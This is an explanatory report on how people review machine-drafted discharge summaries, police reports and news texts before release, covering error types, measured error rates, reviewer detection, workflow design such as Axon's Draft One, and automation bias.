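# Human review of machine-extracted text before release in medicine, law and public communication: workflows, costs and how many errors reviewers catch

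## What is checked before release, and what can be wrong with it

In pre-release review, a person checks a machine-written text and can change or reject it before it reaches its recipient. Hospitals, courts, government offices, police forces and newsrooms use software to produce summaries, notes and messages from longer records, and many of them require a named person to approve each text first. Reviewers are meant to catch the software's mistakes, and how many they catch depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

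In an invented example, a man of 74 spends six days in hospital with heart failure. By the end, his chart contains an admission note, a dozen ward-round notes, a heart scan, blood results and a pharmacist's warning that he must stop taking ibuprofen because of his kidneys. On the last morning, software condenses the chart into a one-page discharge summary. A doctor reads the summary, changes a line and signs it. A nurse prints it and gives it to the man's daughter, who will sort his pills from now on. She has never seen the chart, so she can't check the summary against it.

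Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, describe a system that drafts discharge summaries at a Dutch academic hospital. It runs inside Epic's patient-record software and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate writing word by word). The model receives the patient's problem list and the clinical notes in date order. Lab results and vital signs are included only if someone wrote them in a note. In daily use, doctors must review and edit the drafts. For the study, the researchers switched editing off, and clinicians rated 292 raw drafts alongside the summaries doctors had written for the same patients, without knowing which was which. Both reviewers trusted the doctor's version in 95.5% of cases and the raw draft in 85.3%.

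The source is the record from which the software draws its text, which here is the chart and elsewhere may be an interview transcript or a recording. The draft is the machine-produced text before a person has approved it. The sign-off is the recorded act by which a named person approves a draft for release. A person can easily sign off without reviewing the draft, and the signature does not show whether they opened the chart.

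Reviewers also compare the draft with its source, and the source can be wrong. Stanciuc (2026) reports that the patient watchdog Healthwatch England found AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the note, getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records. Once such a note is in the chart, it becomes source material for the next summary, and a reviewer who compares the two will find that they match even though both are wrong.

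### Copying and rewriting

Software can summarize a patient's chart in a page either by copying the important sentences unchanged or by writing new ones that condense the originals. Someone wrote each copied sentence about that patient, but it may be out of date, for example "kidney function normal" from the first day. A rewritten sentence is a new claim, so someone has to check that the chart supports it.

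Today's systems mostly rewrite rather than copy, for decent reasons. The material for a discharge summary is scattered across admission notes, ward-round entries, operation notes and test results, and roughly 80% of record data is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (2026). Copied out in sequence, it would be repetitive, half-outdated shorthand. Doctors don't write summaries that way either. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries doctors had written of the same stays. The summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences and reflected another 30.5% indirectly. Rewriting is also the easier option with large language models, because they generate new sentences by default and a developer who wants strict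 copying has to build something extra to enforce it.

Some systems combine extraction and summarization. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes software for heart-failure patients that first extracts answers to a fixed list of questions from the record, then writes a summary from them with links to the source documents. Extracting facts first does not guarantee accuracy, however. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 serious unsupported statements in 25 notes when a fact-extraction step preceded the writing step, compared with 4 for a well-structured prompt without that step.

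### Three kinds of error

An unsupported addition is a statement in the draft that the source does not support. A substitution is a wrong detail in place of the correct one. An omission is information in the source that the recipient needs but the draft lacks. The examples below are invented. The medical ones concern the heart patient, and the legal ones concern a lawyer's interview with a woman who witnessed a burglary.

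| Kind of error | In the discharge summary | In the interview summary |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | "Cardiology will see him in two weeks." Nobody has arranged this. | "She recognized the man." She never claimed to. |
| Substitution | His water pill, furosemide, at 80 mg a day instead of 40 mg. | Breaking glass at 10:15 instead of 11:15. |
| Omission | Nothing about stopping ibuprofen. | Nothing about her not wearing her glasses. |

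Real drafts contain all of these errors. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, found follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that no note mentioned, a former drinker described as a former smoker, and a summary that omitted the patient's known blood clot in the lung. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), a summary listed the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of the chart's "moderate", which could change the treatment.

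Summaries that present a speaker's claim as fact are a particular problem in law. For example, "the tenant says he paid in March" becomes "the tenant paid in March." Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) call this error "viewpoint distortion" in *DIAL-SUMMER*. They found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries of conversations between people and a chatbot, all written by the open model Llama 3.3. They consider it acceptable when little is at stake, but in a summary of testimony it would present the disputed point as settled. It counts here as a substitution, because a fact replaces a claim.

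Researchers mostly use the term "hallucination", but they define it differently. Williams and colleagues call a wrong value an inaccuracy (a substitution, in the terms used here) if the correct value is in the source, and a hallucination (an unsupported addition) if the source has no such value. Asgari and colleagues count both as hallucinations, including statements that negate a fact from the consultation. Researchers also disagree about whether an inference, such as adding diabetes to a draft when the chart lists insulin, is an invention. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) objects that strict rules count ordinary clinical reasoning of this sort as fabrication. Such disagreements partly explain why published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, as reported in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026).

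A reviewer who has only the draft can notice contradictions between paragraphs, a dose no doctor would prescribe, or a missing allergy line where the form always has one. A doctor who treated the patient also remembers part of the source and may recall that nobody mentioned rheumatology. But hospital care is shared among a team, and one clinician rarely sees the whole stay. Most additions and substitutions read plausibly. For example, furosemide also comes in 80 mg doses, and a cardiology appointment is expected after heart failure.

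Small qualifying words seem especially prone to error. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) tested summaries by substituting terms, and reports failures on the word "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases for GPT-5-mini and 27 of 46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the names of diseases and abnormalities, the failure rates were 8.1% and 11.7%, respectively. The test was meant to provoke errors, so these are not everyday rates. Still, a reader without the original report has no reason to think the word "suspicious" has been left out.

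To check for any other error, the reviewer has to go back to the source. For a substitution, such as a wrong dose, the reviewer finds the one passage that gives the dose and compares it with the draft. An unsupported addition takes longer, because the reviewer has to confirm that nothing in the chart supports the claim. With an omission, the draft contains no statement to check, so the reviewer must go through the chart, decide which facts matter, and then see whether the draft covers them, as Lin and colleagues point out. The hospital stays they studied averaged about 580 sentences of notes. Competent reviewers also differ on which facts matter, and the doctors in the emergency study agreed somewhat less often about omissions than about the other kinds of error.

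### How often unreviewed drafts are wrong

Two studies from mid-2025 counted errors in uncorrected drafts. Both tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their figures are for a model more than three years old.

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments, most with a different prompt or workflow. Each produced notes from 25 consultation transcripts, nearly all of them from mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors checked every sentence of the 450 notes against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant information that the note lacked. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected. They rated 44% of the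 hallucinations and 16.7% of the omissions as major.

These percentages are easy to misread because the hallucination rate is a share of note sentences and the omission rate is a share of transcript sentences. Notes averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. There were 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations, although a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. The 191 hallucinated sentences were 1.47% of all note sentences, but because notes averaged 29 sentences, they could have been spread over as many as 42% of the notes. The actual share of notes affected was lower because the errors were clustered, with 54 in the fact-extraction experiment alone.

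That bunching is also a reason not to treat the average as the error rate of any actual product. With the same model, one prompt refined over several rounds produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose prompts they were testing. Mock consultations are also probably tidier than real ones.

Williams and colleagues randomly selected 100 real emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. They had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 summarize the doctor's note from each visit, with instructions to include only information from the note, and had emergency-medicine residents check the summaries. Of GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% omitted something relevant and 10% had an inaccuracy. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries and 10% of GPT-3.5's were free of all three.

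This result partly overstates the problem, because 15 of the 48 hallucinations filled in blanks left by removing personal details from the notes, which would not happen with an intact chart. Many more were standard follow-up advice that suited the patient but that the doctor had not written down. Excluding these two kinds, 47% of the summaries were error-free. But the result also understates the errors to expect for a hospital stay, because each summary condensed a single note of about 800 words and a stay generates far more text.

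Most of the errors were not dangerous. A senior emergency doctor rated their potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Three scored 4 or higher. One summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, another left out a stroke alert, and the third left out a measurement of eye pressure. Hallucinations had the lowest average harm of the three kinds of error, which seems to contradict Asgari and colleagues. Much of this disagreement is probably due to different definitions of hallucination. Harmless follow-up advice lowered the average in San Francisco, while Asgari and colleagues counted direct contradictions of the source as hallucinations, and those are among the worst errors a note can have.

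Newer models have largely solved the problem of additions, at least in some tests, but not the problem of omissions. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compares ward-round records for poisoning patients written by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and physicians. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.24 fabrications per record and the physicians 0.28, which is no real difference. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.62 inaccuracies to the physicians' 0.42, and 1.45 omissions to their 0.68. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on all three measures.

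Other 2026 results point the same way. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the hospital-course section for 25 admissions, then showed two clinicians the ten most likely omissions that their detection software found in each draft. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten. They also cite an evaluation of 147 chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT 5.3 and Opus 4.6, on realistic artificial charts, and the best model missed roughly half of the clinically relevant findings. That last figure calls for considerable caution, because seven physicians who took the same summarizing test scored about a tenth as well as the best model. The scoring evidently penalizes the brevity that busy readers want.

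Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports a result that doesn't fit the earlier ones. An automated detector checked summaries from an Epic tool in a seven-hospital system and flagged 11.79% of 40,452 separate pieces of content as hallucinated, or about seven per summary. Physicians had checked the detector on just five summaries, agreeing with it 97% of the time, so the rate could be off by several percentage points, though it is unlikely to be off by ten. The tool also drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes, so most of the chart was excluded before it began writing. Reviewers check the output of hospital products like this one, which evidently differ from good models in laboratory tests.

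Summaries that doctors write themselves also contain errors and omissions. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a comparison of 1,294 summaries in which 45.1% of clinicians' own summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 26.2% of drafts by GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model.

### What remains after review

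The recipient never meets the draft's error rate, only what is left of it. Let p be the share of drafts that contain an error, and let d be the detection rate, the share of errors in drafts that reviewers find and correct. The residual error rate, meaning the share of released texts that still contain an error after review, is then

residual error rate = p(1 − d)

Suppose p is 4% and d is 60%. Of 10,000 drafts, 400 contain an error. Reviewers fix 240 of these and release the other 160, which make up 1.6% of all released texts. If 67% of drafts contained an error, as in the San Francisco figure for GPT-4, the same reviewers would release at least 27% of texts with an error.

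The 1.6% is a minimum because the formula assumes one error per faulty draft. If a faulty draft has n errors and the reviewer finds each with probability d, independently of the rest, the reviewer finds them all with probability dⁿ, and the residual rate becomes p(1 − dⁿ). With three errors per faulty draft, the rate rises from 1.6% to 3.1%. The formula also assumes that reviewers introduce no mistakes of their own and that p and d can change separately. But a better model lowers p and could also lower d through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

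A single value of d also hides differences between kinds of error. In the poisoning study, GPT-5.1 averaged 0.24 additions, 0.62 substitutions and 1.45 omissions per record. If a hypothetical reviewer caught 80% of the additions and substitutions but 30% of the omissions, the average would fall from 2.3 errors per record to about 1.2. The reviewer would have caught nearly half of the errors, but about 85% of those remaining would be omissions.

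## How approval workflows are built

Someone chooses a source, software drafts text from it, and the draft is displayed to a reviewer, who edits it and signs it off. The organization then releases the text and keeps some record of the process. Errors can enter at every step, including some where the reviewer cannot notice them, so the detection rate depends on the design of the whole process as well as on the reviewer's care.

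Draft One is software that writes police reports, made by Axon, the American company behind the Taser and many police body cameras. It turns the audio from an officer's body camera into an account of the incident, by default in the first person, as if the officer had typed it. It is a useful example of these steps because Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May, covers every screen and setting. The market is still young, and KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) describes a "small but growing" number of Michigan departments using AI for this work.

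### Choosing the source and writing the draft

The officer first picks one or more recordings. Software transcribes the sound, and a language model writes the report from the transcript without using the video images. Spitzer-Williams of Axon told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that audio tends to give a more complete account of most incidents. The crime is often over by the time an officer arrives, and the officer's job is then to talk to victims and witnesses. Relying on audio is reasonable for a stolen bicycle, but less so for a fight or an arrest, where a lot can happen without anyone describing it.

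Axon therefore advises officers to say aloud what they see and decide, repeat what people tell them, and translate when a conversation is not in English. The draft is then based partly on the officer's own commentary. If the officer misjudges the scene and voices that misjudgment on camera, the draft will match the recording and still be wrong.

*Police Departments Shouldn’t Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), cites customer reports that Draft One did worse with recordings of long interviews, pursuits and traffic accidents, and with recordings made in places with loud noise or radio chatter.

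By default, officers can draft reports only from recordings assigned to them. A department can lift this limit, and Axon advertises reports that combine footage from several officers. An officer who signs a combined report vouches for some events that only a colleague witnessed.

Officers can also type or dictate extra details before the software writes the report, partly in response to questions it generates from the transcript. The system logs that an officer added details but does not keep them. A supervisor comparing the report with the recording therefore cannot tell a sentence based on those details from an unsupported addition.

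Departments can block the software for certain kinds of incident. The default settings block it for felonies and arrests. Officers enter the incident category themselves, so a blocked officer can go back and choose another, although the audit log records the change. Many departments dropped these limits early on. Stanley quotes Axon executives as saying that agencies were "rapidly turning off the restrictions" and that most of those then using the product used it for all incidents.

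### What the reviewer sees and edits

In one version of the software, the recording and its transcript appear beside the draft. In another, the officer has to click a camera icon to open them. Both keep the source close at hand, which removes a common excuse for not checking it. However, when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read transcripts but not play recordings, until an administrator changes the setting. These reviewers can compare the draft only with another machine-made text. If the software transcribes a witness's "fifteen" as "fifty", the error will be in both texts, and comparing them won't reveal it.

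Axon has built three features to make officers do more than skim. The first flags missing information by writing a bracketed [INSERT] note wherever the recording lacks something the report needs. The officer can't submit the report while any note remains. The notes make omissions visible to the reviewer, which few other features of these workflows do. However, they cover only the gaps the software recognizes, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that officers can delete them. They can then submit the report with the information still missing and no sign of the gap.

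Departments can also have Draft One add obvious errors, which the officer must remove before submitting or copying the text. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels and a suspect whose fate depends on rock-paper-scissors. The errors appear only once the officer inserts the draft into the report, so even an officer who read the preview carefully must read the text again.

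Removing a planted sentence about a squirrel proves that the officer read it, but not that they compared the report with the recording, because the error is obvious without it. Real mistakes can be just as absurd. *Axon stories* describes an AI-written police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. But removing squirrels is poor practice for catching harder errors, such as a wrong time or a remark attributed to the wrong person. Planted errors would have to resemble real ones to be useful for estimating a detection rate.

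Stanley quotes Axon's chief executive on how police departments responded to even this limited feature: "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it." The remark dates from 2024 or earlier, and the feature was still optional in May 2026.

The last of the three is a minimum amount of editing, which departments can set at 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the draft's words. They can make it binding or have the software show only a warning. Deleting words, moving them and filling an [INSERT] gap all count towards the minimum, but removing a planted error does not.

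This rule measures how much of the draft an officer changes. An officer with an accurate draft has to change it anyway, and one who finds a single wrong dose, name or time has to alter dozens of other words as well. Officers may be able to meet the minimum by swapping two paragraphs, without opening the transcript, and needless rewording can introduce new mistakes. The rule does have some value because it stops officers from submitting an untouched draft, but it will fit less well as drafts improve. Axon is building a feature that learns each department's style so that officers have fewer edits to make, and a fixed minimum would then push them to change text that is already fine.

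Officers can also discard a draft, which Axon recommends when fixing it would take longer than writing the report from scratch. Approval systems need this option because a reviewer who can only edit a bad draft will tend to keep its structure and its omissions.

Software safeguards can fail too. According to EFF, Axon told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards on at least three occasions.

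### Sign-off and release

Before submitting the report or copying its full text, the officer must type their name under a statement. In the default wording, which departments can change, the officer acknowledges using Draft One, confirms reviewing the report in detail, and declares it "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events." The officer also agrees to testify to its accuracy if needed.

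The statement concerns the officer's memory and does not mention the recording, so an officer can sign it truthfully without having played any of the footage. This wording has some justification, since the officer was there and can remember smells, gestures and things that happened off camera. But Stanley argues that what people see afterwards changes their memory. An officer who reads a fluent account of the incident before writing their own may come to remember it that way. In Stanley's view, the footage and the officer's recollection should be two separate pieces of evidence, and a report drafted from the footage leaves only the footage and a summary of it. Stanley suggests instead that officers record a spoken account and have software transcribe and tidy it, with the audio kept on file.

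Axon compares Draft One to an existing practice in which officers phone in their reports and then sign off on the written version. Officers sign off in both cases, but an officer who phones in a report supplies the account and later checks whether the text matches what they said. With Draft One, the software supplies the account and the officer decides whether it seems right, which is easier to do carelessly.

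The sign-off also has a gap. Before signing, an officer can copy up to half of the draft in pieces of at most 250 characters. For a draft of 2,500 characters, that allows five full-length pieces. Each is only two or three sentences long, but a single sentence can identify a suspect.

If the department uses Axon's own records system, the officer signs when submitting the report, and the text goes to a supervisor within the same system. If it uses another company's system, the officer signs, then copies the text and pastes it there. Draft One cannot then prevent the officer, or anyone else with access, from changing the pasted text. The signature stays in Axon's log, but the report may no longer match the text the officer signed.

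An approved text has to stay unchanged because the sign-off applies only to the exact version the reviewer read. Suppose a doctor approves a heart patient's discharge summary at 10:00. At 10:20 a new blood result arrives, the software regenerates the page, and the nurse prints the new version with the doctor's name still at the bottom. The new version may be better, but no doctor has read it. The same problem arises when someone shortens an approved press release to fit a web page, or when a program translates an approved letter.

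Errors that enter after review have a detection rate of zero. Let r be the residual error rate just after sign-off, and let q be the share of texts in which a later change introduces an error. If the two are independent, the share of texts that reach their recipients with an error is

1 − (1 − r)(1 − q)

If r is 1.6%, as in the earlier example, and q is 1%, the result is 2.6%. Late changes in one text out of a hundred would increase the number of faulty texts by more than half, and improving the reviewers would not reduce that increase.

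A system can prevent changes after sign-off by locking the text, storing it with the signer's name and the time, and releasing only the stored copy. One way to enforce the lock is a hash, a short string that a program computes from the text. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, so the system can recompute it just before release and block the release if the two don't match. Anyone who wants to change an approved text then has to create a new version and get a new sign-off. EU rules on public information also address changes after sign-off.

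A locked summary can become out of date because the source may change after the text is locked. If the 10:20 blood result means that the man should halve one of his pills, the locked summary still gives the old dose. A workable system has to alert the doctor to new results and make it easy to reopen the summary. Otherwise staff will write corrections on the printout by hand.

### Records of who wrote what

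EFF investigated Draft One in 2025 using documents it obtained from police departments. Its main objection was that the software kept neither the original draft nor any later version. The draft was lost once an officer pasted the text into the report and closed the window. The logs recorded little more than the officer's request for a draft and signing of the statement. Nobody could tell from a finished report which sentences the software had written or which errors the officer had fixed.

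Axon deliberately chose not to store the original draft. A product manager explained at a roundtable that the company wanted to spare police departments and prosecutors "more disclosure headaches." Another Axon representative argued that officers who type a report in a word processor don't have to save every version either. EFF answered that one person writes all the versions in a word processor, while Draft One's text comes from both the company and the officer.

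EFF's side of this argument is stronger, at least for anyone who wants to know whether review works, because counting the errors that officers correct requires the text as it was before they corrected it. The missing drafts also make it less clear who is responsible for the report. EFF warned in December 2025 that an officer whose testimony contradicts the report could say "the AI wrote that", and nobody could easily show otherwise. EFF adds that careless editing is a very different offense from lying on the stand.

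Police reports written with AI can be hard to find afterward. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required each one to end with a line disclosing the use of AI, and it found more than 3,000 reports from about four months by searching for the product's name. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to produce such a list. The disclosure line is optional, and Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) covers documents, uncovered by the journalist Tekendra Parmar, that show agencies turning such safeguards off.

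Replying to criticism, Axon maintained that Draft One has safeguards "to make its use visible at every stage" and controls that keep officers involved. The company has since changed the product to keep original drafts, which were previously missing. A California law in force since January 1, 2026 requires a disclosure on every page of an AI-assisted police report. It also requires departments to preserve the original AI draft, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. Axon scheduled a draft-retention feature for December 2025, saying that the feature supported new legislation of this kind. Administrators can now download the original drafts, filtered by officer or by recording. The May 2026 guide also describes a report that lists Draft One use by all of a department's officers, which EFF had been unable to find in the earlier documentation.

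EFF's main objection no longer holds for departments that turn on draft retention, because someone can compare the first draft with the final report. But retention is off by default and available only in the United States. The system saves the draft as it was before the officer began editing, without the planted errors, and doesn't save the edited versions in between. A comparison therefore shows how much changed in total, but not whether the officer or a supervisor made a given correction, or whether anyone looked at the recording first.

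Some recipients are refusing AI-assisted text for now, whatever record comes with it. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept narratives written with the help of AI.

### Who does the checking

Draft One relies mainly on review by someone who was present. That reviewer knows things that the source does not contain and that software therefore cannot show to anyone else. An officer can notice that the draft puts the suspect on the wrong side of the road even if nobody mentioned the road on camera. A doctor who examined the patient may spot a wrong diagnosis that the draft copied accurately from the chart. But this reviewer also fills gaps from memory without noticing them, and may have an interest in the result. Stanley notes that an officer without good grounds for a search might find some in the draft, because the microphone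 picked up a background sound the officer never heard.

A colleague who was not present when the information was gathered has less to check the text against. *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (CJR, 2026) describes this arrangement in part of the newsroom of Cleveland.com and the *Plain Dealer*, two linked news outlets in Ohio. Reporters gather the information, and an "AI rewrite specialist" has a chatbot turn it into articles and then checks the facts. The editor hoped reporters would spend more time reporting and less time typing. The specialist can compare the article with the reporter's notes but did not hear the interview, so a mistake in the notes will get through unless something seems odd enough to prompt a call to the reporter. However, someone new to the story will notice, as a reader would, when it lacks an explanation that the reporter fills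 in without thinking. A colleague also has less reason to protect the account. Such a reviewer can vouch that the text matches the source, and their sign-off statement should claim only that.

Professional translators who correct machine translations, a job they call post-editing, have the source and the draft side by side and in the same order, which makes omissions far easier to catch than in a summary. A translation should contain everything, so any sentence in the original without a counterpart is a mistake, whereas a summary leaves out most sentences and the reviewer has to judge which ones it should have kept. The translator knows what the original means and how the wording will come across to readers, which the officer or doctor who wrote it usually can't judge in the other language. But a good translator will also translate a wrong dose as written, because the translator is responsible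 only for the wording and whoever issued the original remains responsible for the facts. Responsibility is divided similarly when an editor polishes a draft in a single language, but the editor often has no source to compare it with and can change the meaning of a sentence while improving its style.

Many organizations have two people check in turn. If the first finds an error with probability d₁ and the second, independently, with probability d₂, then together they find it with probability

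1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because errors that are hard for one reviewer to spot tend to be hard for the other. For example, if half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, each still catches 60% overall. Together they catch 99% of the easy errors but only 51% of the hard ones, which is 75% of the total. The figure falls further if either reviewer checks less carefully because they are relying on the other.

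A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers have different information. An officer and a supervisor who read only the draft will both miss an incorrect time, but one of them has a good chance of catching it if the officer checks the draft against memory and the supervisor checks it against the recording. Someone also has to decide in advance what each reviewer is responsible for, because if both sign the same general statement, each can blame the other for an error.

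### Norwegian newsrooms that check every item

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), written by a professor at the University of Bergen, describes how three Norwegian news organizations check AI-written text. Trattner has a conflict of interest. Schibsted Media, which owns two of the newspapers involved, helps fund Trattner's research center, as does one of the papers, and Trattner is preparing a grant application with a third. None of the three organizations had measured how long its checks took, so the times below are an editor's estimates.

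VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day and has a model suggest a headline, search terms and other details for each. A second model checks each suggestion before a journalist sees it. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. The journalist then checks the suggestions that passed, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Running the cheaper automated check first spares people the worst drafts. The rejection rate doesn't show what share of bad suggestions the second model catches, because some of those it rejected may have been fine and the number of bad ones that passed is unknown.

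The regional daily *Bergens Tidende* currently uses AI to shorten its stories but not to write them. Its reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, and a model writes a short version of each finished story. Its reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does. The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes and the editor's another minute or two, while writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. About one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. Hallucinations "almost never" occur, and as far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

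A reporter checking text extracted from their own article works in nearly ideal conditions. The only source is an article of modest length, which the reporter wrote and has just finished working on. Even omissions are easy to find, because the reporter already has a view of what matters most. A doctor who signs a discharge summary after six days of shared care has none of these advantages, so the newspaper's good record is weak evidence about review in hospitals. That record also includes only the errors that people noticed.

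Experience elsewhere in Norway is less positive. An employee of Schibsted Media's AI unit told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. Trattner suggests that a narrow task may produce fewer errors, that a reviewer who knows the material may catch them faster, or both. The newsletter News Machines lists errors from VGX, an experimental project at VG, including a published summary that contained the system's internal reasoning. This error would be obvious to anyone reading the summary, so either nobody read it before publication or whoever did wasn't paying attention.

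Fjell-Ljom, a small local paper in the mountain town of Røros, has tried AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026, for work such as summarizing documents, rewriting press releases and drafting articles. Its chief editor, Vold (2026), reports in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test") that the AI invented quotations, mixed up dates and sums, left out context, and drew conclusions more confident than the sources allowed. Several times, it added quotations when summarizing meeting minutes that contained none. Their content wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said those words. Having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem.

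The newspaper began by asking which model was best and ended up working on the workflow around it. According to Vold, errors appeared where the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided when a human must check. A person now makes the final decision whenever a task calls for journalistic judgment or a mistake would have serious consequences. The newspaper uses fixed rules instead of a language model where they can do the job.

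It also runs its model on its own computer, so the model changes only when the paper replaces it. Vendors can update a model that runs on their servers, and reviewers who have learned where the old version makes mistakes may then look in the wrong places. The paper gives up some quality, because local models are not always as strong. Vold also concedes that the paper has no fixed set of tests to rerun whenever something changes, and plans to build one.

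Careful review takes staff time, which newsrooms are short of. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that human oversight is under pressure in almost every newsroom its author spoke to, regardless of how each governs its use of AI.

### Draft replies in a hospital record system

Patients increasingly message their doctors through a hospital's website or app, and some record systems, including Epic's, can draft the replies. A model writes each draft from the patient's message and parts of the chart. The clinician sees the draft in their inbox and can start from it or from a blank reply. Sending the reply both approves and releases it. The workflow typically doesn't require a signed statement, a minimum amount of editing or a second reader.

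This design suits short texts in large numbers, because a clinician who had to type their name under a declaration forty times a day would soon do it without thinking. It also avoids the copying problem in Draft One, because the clinician approves and sends the text from the same screen and the system stores what it sent. But the clinician approves each reply with one click in a long list of messages, and sees a half-finished reply before starting to think about the question.

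Checking the reply against the patient's message, which is short and usually on the same screen, is easier than checking it against the chart. Suppose a man with heart failure asks what he can take for a sore knee, and the draft recommends ibuprofen. The reply is polite and complete, but the pharmacist's warning is several screens away. His regular doctor may remember it. A colleague covering the inbox would have to look it up, and nothing in the draft prompts them to do so. Patients can write back about a garbled sentence or the wrong name, but this man has no reason to question a common painkiller.

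## Why reviewers overlook errors

A careful colleague could still approve the ibuprofen reply. In experiments, pilots, radiologists and ordinary readers miss errors even when the evidence is in front of them and they are trying to do well. Most of these experiments used instruments, images or short videos instead of documents, so they are more useful for explaining how a reviewer can fail than for predicting how often it will happen.

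### Deferring to the machine

Research on automation bias began in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI and medical diagnosis. Computers had taken over much of the work of monitoring cockpit instruments, and psychologists wanted to know whether crews still watched the instruments themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flight task with gauges that were always accurate. Some students also had a reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. When the computer failed to report an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. Most also followed the computer's recommendation when the gauges contradicted it.

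Both results resemble errors in document review. A reviewer who approves a wrong dose with the chart open is like someone who follows a bad recommendation. A reviewer may also never think about ibuprofen because the draft doesn't mention it, much as people miss an event that isn't announced.

Professional pilots did no better in a related simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. After a false engine-fire message, they shut down the engine even though the other instruments showed nothing wrong. Many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed.

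The best-known medical experiment is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

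| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, of whom there were only five, got fewer than half of these images right. The radiologists' job was easier in at least one respect than reviewing a discharge summary, because they had a single claim to check and everything they needed to check it was on the screen.

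Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how they would have graded the same images alone. Some of the difference between 80% and 20% arose because wrong suggestions misled them, and some because right ones helped them. A 2026 simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, has a similar problem. It counts any response that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake without AI.

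Studies that use a simulated tool have other problems. No hospital would keep a system that was wrong on 30% of images, and a radiologist in a study knows that no patient is waiting for the result. These differences probably distort the result in opposite directions, because low stakes may make people less careful while frequent errors should make them more alert. Radiologists could therefore be more likely to accept the errors of a real, more accurate tool. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for a hypothesis, but as too weak to establish how large the effect is in practice.

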